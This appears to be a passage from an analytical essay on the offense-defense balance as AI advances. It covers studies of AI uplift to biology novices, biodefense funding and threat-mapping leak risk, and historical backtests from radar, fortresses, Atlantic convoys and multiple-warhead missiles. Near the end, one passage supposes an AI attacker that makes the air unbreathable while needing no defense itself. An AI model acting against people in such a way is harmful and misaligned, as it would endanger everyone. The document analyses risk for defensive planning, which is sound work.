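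Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

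AI helped much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a 3.5-fold increase; the paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio. AI didn't help on one virology test that required long written answers.

Faulty plans may explain part of the difference between the two studies, which otherwise seems to show that hands-on skill is the main barrier and that AI can't teach it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamines the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned the task correctly, and that only 12 of them (21%) succeeded in the laboratory. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could work, which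 puts the success rate at the hands-on stage as high as 41%. Many of the others had followed wrong advice of a kind that 2026 models no longer give, so this explanation is less reassuring than a lack of hands-on skill.

So the 1.4-fold estimate describes the models of mid-2025, and a modeler who keeps it constant until 2030 would be making a fixed-offense argument. Higher values are worth trying too. To cancel a 2.6-fold rise in successful attacks, a new defense has to stop 62% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and to cancel a tenfold rise it has to stop 90%.

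The trial also tested only novices, and trained people may be the greater worry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that several cases involved scientists, and that Anthropic couldn't tell whether their research was legitimate. These cases can't give the number of attempts *N*, because some may have been vaccine research and Anthropic can't see what people do with other companies' models or with open ones on their own computers.

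RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, suggests that biology currently favors offense and that AI may tilt the balance further. According to *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. The transmission figures are consistent with both views. Few buildings have the equipment today, so an attacker would face almost none of the eighteenfold cut. At high coverage, the same measures would stop many diseases from spreading, including ones nobody had predicted.

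### Making defense grow with AI

Red Queen Bio, a company that launched in November 2025, wants defense to keep pace with offense through *defensive co-scaling*, or tying both the technology and the funding of defense to AI progress. It works with AI companies to map biological threats that AI makes possible, and uses their models and automated laboratories to develop treatments in advance. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with the antibody company AbTherx (2026).

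The technical half of the plan has a clear logic, since a better model improves the design of treatments as it increases the threat. But AI speeds up design more than it speeds up safety trials and manufacturing. Equal growth isn't enough if each treatment works against only one threat. Suppose AI makes 100 threats possible and the company has treatments for 50. If both numbers grow tenfold, the company still covers half, but the number of uncovered threats rises from 50 to 500, and an attacker needs only one. Clean air and good masks don't have this problem because they work against most airborne diseases. Co-scaling is more promising for treatments that each cover a whole family of viruses.

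The financial half is less developed. The company argues that governments can't increase biodefense budgets exponentially, and is looking at funding models such as catastrophe insurance. Suppose insurers thought AI added a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and a defense that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year. This would tie funding to the danger, which is better than tying it to AI companies' spending. But nobody can estimate that probability reliably, and no insurer could pay out $1 trillion, so governments would probably have to require the insurance and cover the largest losses.

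Investment in defenses against AI-enabled bioweapons has been small so far. OpenAI led Red Queen Bio's first funding round of $15 million, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). That is 0.003% of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have pledged for the Stargate data centers. Project BioShield, the US program that buys finished treatments and vaccines, was on track to lose $100 million in funding, more than six times the amount of the round.

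OpenAI's investment gives a company that contributes to the risk a reason to pay for defenses, but also a financial interest in the claim that defense can keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board member were due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio because they had invested in its parent company. OpenAI said neither took part in approving the deal. Outside scientists should still be the ones to judge whether the treatments work.

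OpenAI also has a program, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, that offers vetted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and opens the model to selected government partners. The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building DNA screening based on what a sequence does, and the vaccine coalition with the 100-day goal. The announcement names goals and partners but gives no results, so a modeler can count the program as effort but can't yet credit it with reducing risk.

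OpenAI's longer plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), acknowledges the main limit, which is that "Biology is physical" and progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinics and public trust. It lists clean-air technology and better masks among the things AI might help develop. OpenAI also promises to measure both the misuse that models enable and the defenses they improve. For a co-evolution model, the most useful measurements would be how many days the program takes off a vaccine's development and how many more dangerous orders the new screening catches.

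Like any head start, vetted access helps most with work that defenders can finish before comparable open models appear, such as updating screening software.

### Research that could help either side

Researchers preparing a treatment for a threat that doesn't exist yet have to work out what the threat might be. A list of possible threats that notes which ones lack a treatment would also help an attacker. When Red Queen Bio launched, online critics worried about this and complained that the company said too little about its methods and safeguards. Supporters answered that the danger was coming anyway and that somebody had to prepare for it. Both points are reasonable, and which one matters more depends on how likely the research is to leak.

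Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%. A threat-mapping program lowers it to 0.7% if its findings stay secret but raises it to 2% if they leak. If the chance of a leak is *q*, the program reduces risk only when

0.7% × (1 − *q*) + 2% × *q* < 1%

This holds when *q* is below about 23%. A leak is permanent and the program could run for decades, so even a small yearly risk can reach that threshold. A 2% chance of a leak each year adds up to 23% in about 13 years. The treatments have to arrive well before then, and the program should hold as little dangerous information as it can.

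OpenAI's plan does not approve its model for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful. That rule covers the clearest cases, but Anthropic has had difficulty telling legitimate research from harmful research, which suggests that many other cases will be hard to judge.

Defenses differ greatly in how much they reveal to an attacker. Air filters and mask stockpiles reveal almost nothing. Publishing a weakness in DNA screening reveals something, so it mattered that the Microsoft team arranged the repair first. Mapping new threats reveals the most. If two programs would reduce risk equally, a modeler should favor the one whose findings would do less harm if leaked, which will often be air filtration.

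## Checking the model against past shifts in attack and defense

A modeler can't wait ten years to find out whether a forecast was right, but can test the model on the past. *Backtesting* means making a forecast for a past date, using only what people knew then, and comparing it with what happened. For attack and defense, it helps to start from a forecast that somebody actually made and ask four questions:

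1. What did the forecast hold fixed?
2. Which defense arrived, and how long did it take?
3. How much harm came first?
4. What did the attackers do next?

The main hazard in backtesting is hindsight. Nobody had radar in 1932, so a model that starts in that year shouldn't include it. The model could instead assign a probability to the event "someone finds a way to locate aircraft in cloud". At 10% a year, the chance of that by 1940 would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Radar's arrival alone doesn't show that 57% was right, so the check needs many backtests, in which about 57% of the defenses given that chance should have arrived.

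### The bomber and the radar chain

"The bomber will always get through," Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932. In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) gave a reason that others could check: bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, and defenders would have to search perhaps 100 cubic miles of cloud to find them. He said no country had enough aircraft for that, so the only defense was to kill civilians faster than the enemy did. Baldwin expected bombs to improve but did not allow for better ways of finding bombers.

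In February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and a colleague detected a bomber by its radio echo. A year later they could detect one 75 miles away, according to the Science Museum's *Robert Watson-Watt and the triumph of radar*. Britain had three radar stations by 1937 and 20 by 1939 (Bawdsey Radar, 2024). Control rooms combined the radar plots with sightings from ground observers and directed fighters to the bombers, so pilots no longer had to patrol all day. In the summer of 1940, less than eight years after Baldwin's speech, this system helped the Royal Air Force defeat Germany's daytime campaign.

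Baldwin was still nearly right about night bombing. Watson-Watt had predicted in 1936 that radar would push an enemy to attack in darkness or cloud, and German bombers did switch to night raids. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* describes the early night fighters as largely ineffectual. Night defense began to become effective only with the Beaufighter, a fighter that carried its own radar and first used it successfully on November 19, 1940. According to *The Blitz*, bombing killed 41,480 people in Britain between September 1940 and May 1941. The daytime defense also benefited from a mistake by Hermann Göring, the commander of the German air force, who doubted in August 1940 that attacks on radar stations were worth continuing, because none had gone out of action.

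British officials also made numerical forecasts, which are easier to check. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history (1950), explains how they did it. From a few raids in 1917–18, the Air Staff estimated 50 casualties per ton of bombs. As estimates of German bombing capacity rose, officials kept multiplying by 50, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from. The resulting forecast was 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured in 60 days. Another chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, puts the actual toll for the whole war at about 60,000 dead and 235,000 injured.

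The forecast implied 36,000 tons of bombs in 60 days. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons, twice as much, but over more than five years. Each ton caused about 4 casualties instead of the forecast 50, and only 15 to 20 even in large cities. A modeler who compared only the death tolls would have missed that the forecast was too low on total tonnage and too high on casualties per ton.

Titmuss attributes part of the gap to poor evidence and part to measures that protected civilians. These measures complicate any backtest, because a frightening forecast can lead people to build defenses that keep it from coming true. Britain paid for radar in large part because it feared bombers. It would therefore be unfair to call the 1930s forecasts foolish, although officials could have examined the multiplier.

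They also underestimated homelessness, which they weren't concentrating on. Bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed, and the number of homeless surprised the authorities. Baldwin had expected war to break every agreement on weapons, but Germany never dropped poison gas on British cities. A model that includes only technical defenses would miss this kind of restraint.

### Fortresses and machine guns

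High stone walls protected medieval cities until siege cannon became powerful enough to break them. Ottoman guns helped take Constantinople in 1453 after a siege of under eight weeks, and in 1494 a French army with mobile bronze cannon took Italian castles in days or hours. Italian engineers responded by making walls lower and thicker, backing them with earth, and adding angled bastions from which defenders could fire along every stretch. Anyone who had forecast the end of the fortress in 1494 would have wrongly assumed that walls would keep their old shape. The new design spread over several decades. Ostend, in present-day Belgium, held out for more than three years after a siege began in 1601.

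A city had to be able to afford such walls. Siena started building them in the 1550s, ran short of money, and surrendered to a besieging army in 1555 with much of the work unfinished. A model that tracked only whether the angled fortress had been invented would have classified Siena as safe.

Attackers eventually got past border forts with larger armies, a change that had little to do with guns. Van Evera explains that revolutionary France's armies were large enough to march past the forts without leaving most of their soldiers behind for sieges.

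In 1914 the attackers overlooked a shift in favor of defense. The French general Joseph Joffre had argued for a larger standing army because he expected the war to be decided before reservists could mobilize, which took three to four weeks. French and German plans both relied on rapid attack. But armies already had machine guns, accurate rifles and barbed wire, and Van Evera adds that defenders could bring reinforcements by rail faster than invaders could advance. About 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22, 1914 alone, and the war lasted more than four years.

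The right forecast was possible, since the Polish financier Ivan Bloch predicted in the late 1890s that modern firepower would force armies into trenches and make a quick victory impossible. The backtest also shows why a stronger defense doesn't always mean less harm. Attacks became more likely to fail, but governments kept ordering them. Van Evera concludes that beliefs about the balance between attack and defense affect the risk of war even more than the actual balance does, so a model needs a variable for what attackers *think* will work.

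### The Atlantic convoys

During the Second World War, Britain depended on merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoys, groups with warships as escorts. German submarines, called U-boats, hunted them in packs. *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*, a US Navy analysis, gives the losses to submarines worldwide:

| Month | Ships sunk | Gross tons |
|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | 116 | 712,000 |
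| January 1943 | 35 | 203,000 |
| February 1943 | 63 | 359,000 |
| March 1943 | 107 | 627,000 |
| April 1943 | 56 | 328,000 |
| May 1943 | 50 | 265,000 |
| June 1943 | 20 | 96,000 |

A modeler who stopped in January 1943 would have thought the defense was winning because shipping losses had fallen, but the main cause was bad weather. Stopping in March would have led to the opposite mistake, which Britain's Naval Staff nearly made. According to *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a chapter of Stephen Roskill's official naval history (1956), the staff thought convoys might stop being an effective defense. In June, 850 ships crossed in the main North Atlantic convoys, and submarines sank none of them.

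Roskill credits three additions to the convoy system: groups of warships that could rush to a threatened convoy, small aircraft carriers, and land-based aircraft with enough range to cover the middle of the ocean. Even one or two aircraft could stop a U-boat pack from gathering, because the U-boats had to dive when they saw an aircraft and then lost contact with the convoy.

None of this was new in 1943. A small carrier had protected convoys to Gibraltar in September 1941, 18 months before such ships reached the North Atlantic routes. By the end of 1942, the US Navy had received 52 of the long-range bombers that convoys needed, but it used many of its bombers in the Pacific. In February 1943, Britain's Coastal Command had only one squadron with the full range. By mid-April, 41 such aircraft were in service over the Atlantic. So the longest delay came from deciding who should get the equipment,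 which a model covering only invention and manufacturing would leave out.

Each side also kept countering the other's technology. After U-boats got receivers in October 1942 that could detect Allied radar, aircraft sightings of U-boats in the Bay of Biscay fell from nine per 1,000 hours of patrol to four. Early in 1943, the Allies introduced shorter-wavelength radar that the receivers couldn't detect, and sightings rose to 11. The Germans didn't work out why during this period. Some U-boats then stayed on the surface to fight aircraft with guns. They shot some down, but were easier targets for the rest.

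The choice of measure matters here too. The loss rate in the main North Atlantic convoys peaked at about 5% per crossing, and at that rate a ship that made 12 crossings would have had a 46% chance of being sunk. Despite this danger to crews, the Allied fleet was growing, because shipyards built about 1,026,000 tons a month between October 1942 and June 1943, while total losses from all causes averaged 491,000 tons a month.

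We should be careful about assigning credit for the turnaround. Fisher's *Numbers are Essential* notes that historians have offered many explanations for why the Allies went from destroying 14 U-boats a month in early 1943 to 40 in May. The early accounts left out an important factor: the Allies were reading many of the U-boats' coded messages, which Britain kept secret until the 1970s. Anyone who fitted a model to Roskill's history when it came out would probably have given the ships and aircraft too much credit.

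### A defense that led to more warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down nuclear missiles, and the United States planned its own system. American strategists worried that the Soviet interceptors might eventually stop many American missiles. Putting several warheads on each missile was a cheap response, because a defender has to stop each warhead separately.

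Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and the other side can intercept 40 warheads, so 60 get through. If the attacker responds by putting three warheads on each missile, 260 of the 300 get through, compared with 100 if nobody had built a defense. This is the case where defense amplifies the danger, at least in terms of the damage a war would do.

The real numbers moved in the same direction. The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 with three warheads, and the United States eventually deployed 550 of these missiles, carrying 1,650 warheads. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a limit of 200 interceptors each, which they later halved. But the treaty didn't restrict missiles with multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union soon deployed its own, so limiting a defense may not undo the offense it encouraged.

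American planners wanted more warheads to hit more targets as well as to get past interceptors, and might have built the extra warheads even without missile defense. A modeler who attributed all the growth in warheads to missile defense would overestimate its effect.

### What the cases have in common

Five cases are too few for percentages, but a few patterns appear in several of them:

| Pattern | Where it appears | Exceptions |
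|---|---|---|
| Serious harm comes before the defense works | Siege cannon, night bombing, U-boats | Daytime bombing of Britain; 1914, when the defense came first |
| Getting a defense into use takes longer than inventing it | Fortresses, radar, air cover for convoys | 1914, when armies already had the weapons |
| Attackers switch to something the defense doesn't cover | Armies that bypassed forts, night bombing, multiple warheads | U-boats in 1943, which tried several changes without regaining the advantage |
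| A defense needs several parts that work together | Radar and fighters, convoys and aircraft, trenches and railroads | The angled fortress, which one city could build by itself |

The exception for daytime bombing was partly luck, because Germany didn't begin mass attacks on London until a year after the war started. If Germany had attacked in 1937, Britain would have had three radar stations instead of 20.

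These patterns are useful for testing a model's structure, but much less useful for choosing its numbers. A model that puts a defense into use the day it is invented, or never lets the attacker change methods, would have failed on most of these cases. Radar took about four years to go from its first trial to a working chain of stations, and the fortress took decades, but we can't infer from either delay how long it takes to install air filters.

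### Does the balance rarely change?

Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* might seem to contradict these cases. He shows that war deaths per person have varied greatly since 1400 with almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes. Similarly, he notes that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the internet, and that reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

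Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that helps attack more than defense, or the reverse, may therefore leave the balance of power largely unchanged.

This evidence counts against the idea that every powerful technology causes a lasting rise in harm. But Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that it is less reassuring than it looks, because war deaths don't measure the balance between any particular pair of opponents. The First World War, for example, killed millions partly because defense was strong. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, where the trend looks more like a long-run gain for conquerors. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups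 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1%.

Tabarrok's chart also uses a *logarithmic scale*, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. A rise from 2 to 20 deaths per 100,000 people takes up as much height as a rise from 20 to 200, though in a world of eight billion people the first adds about 1.4 million deaths and the second about 14 million. O'Keefe agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this scale makes the record look steadier than it was, but also with Tabarrok that the lack of a trend is interesting.

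The worst wars have become deadlier. O'Keefe finds no conflict in the data that killed more than 100 per 100,000 people worldwide before 1600, but several per century afterwards. A commenter suggested that earlier wars killed a smaller share of the world's population because they were local. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5% of the population, a higher share than the world wars killed worldwide, but it hardly affected the global total. If the commenter is right, weapons may not have become much deadlier relative to defenses, but more countries now suffer at the same time, which is still a concern for global catastrophic risk.

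O'Keefe's strongest objection is that even a brief advantage can be decisive. If one group conquers another, the losers gain nothing when the balance later returns to normal. An AI also might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. If it made the air unbreathable, people would need sealed shelters and the AI wouldn't. Tabarrok's explanation for stability would then fail, because it relies on the attacker also being a defender.

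Other critics point out that a lone attacker can do more harm than before, even if the balance between countries hasn't changed. A soldier with a musket could fire about three shots a minute. In 2017, one gunman in Las Vegas fired more than 1,000 rounds in about ten minutes and killed 60 people. Charts of war deaths don't include mass shootings, and this one, at about 0.02 deaths per 100,000 Americans, would be far too small to see on them anyway. Total harm from such attacks has stayed fairly low because few people attempt them. In the formula for expected harm, *d* has risen while *N* has stayed small, so a flat total isn't evidence of a good defense.

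The record on hacking has a similar gap. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or almost fivefold overall, which he considers roughly in line with the growth of the economy and the internet's share of it. But harm stayed manageable while defenders kept spending more, so the record can't show what would have happened if they had stopped. It also ends before the surge in exploited software flaws in 2026.

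### What the past can't show

Surviving records come mostly from people whose defenses worked. Suppose siege cannon threaten 100 cities. Seventy rebuild their walls in time, and attackers destroy the other 30 along with their archives. A historian who reads the surviving chronicles would conclude that every city rebuilt in time, when only 70% did.

People also remember dramatic cases. Baldwin's speech is famous because radar followed it, and the U-boat war because it turned around so suddenly. People write less about threats that never arrived or defenses that failed against minor dangers. To estimate how often defense catches up, a modeler should follow every threat that a committee discussed in, say, 1932, including those that now seem dull.

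Defenders also had time to respond to past shifts. Watson-Watt had over four years between the first radar trial and the start of the war. AI might shorten the equivalent of that trial to weeks, but someone would still have to build the towers and train the operators. It therefore makes sense to take the length of each stage from history and ask which stages AI would speed up, instead of reusing the total time.

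Of the attacks in these cases, only a nuclear war could have ended civilization, and it never happened. Britain could improve its night fighters after night bombing had killed thousands of people, and the Allies could send more aircraft in April after losing 107 ships in March. A model can reproduce these recoveries perfectly and still be far too optimistic about a danger that allows no second attempt. One way to test for this is to rerun the backtests but end each simulation at the attacker's first major success. Under that harsher rule, the angled fortress, the radar-equipped night fighter and air cover for the Atlantic convoys would all have come too late.
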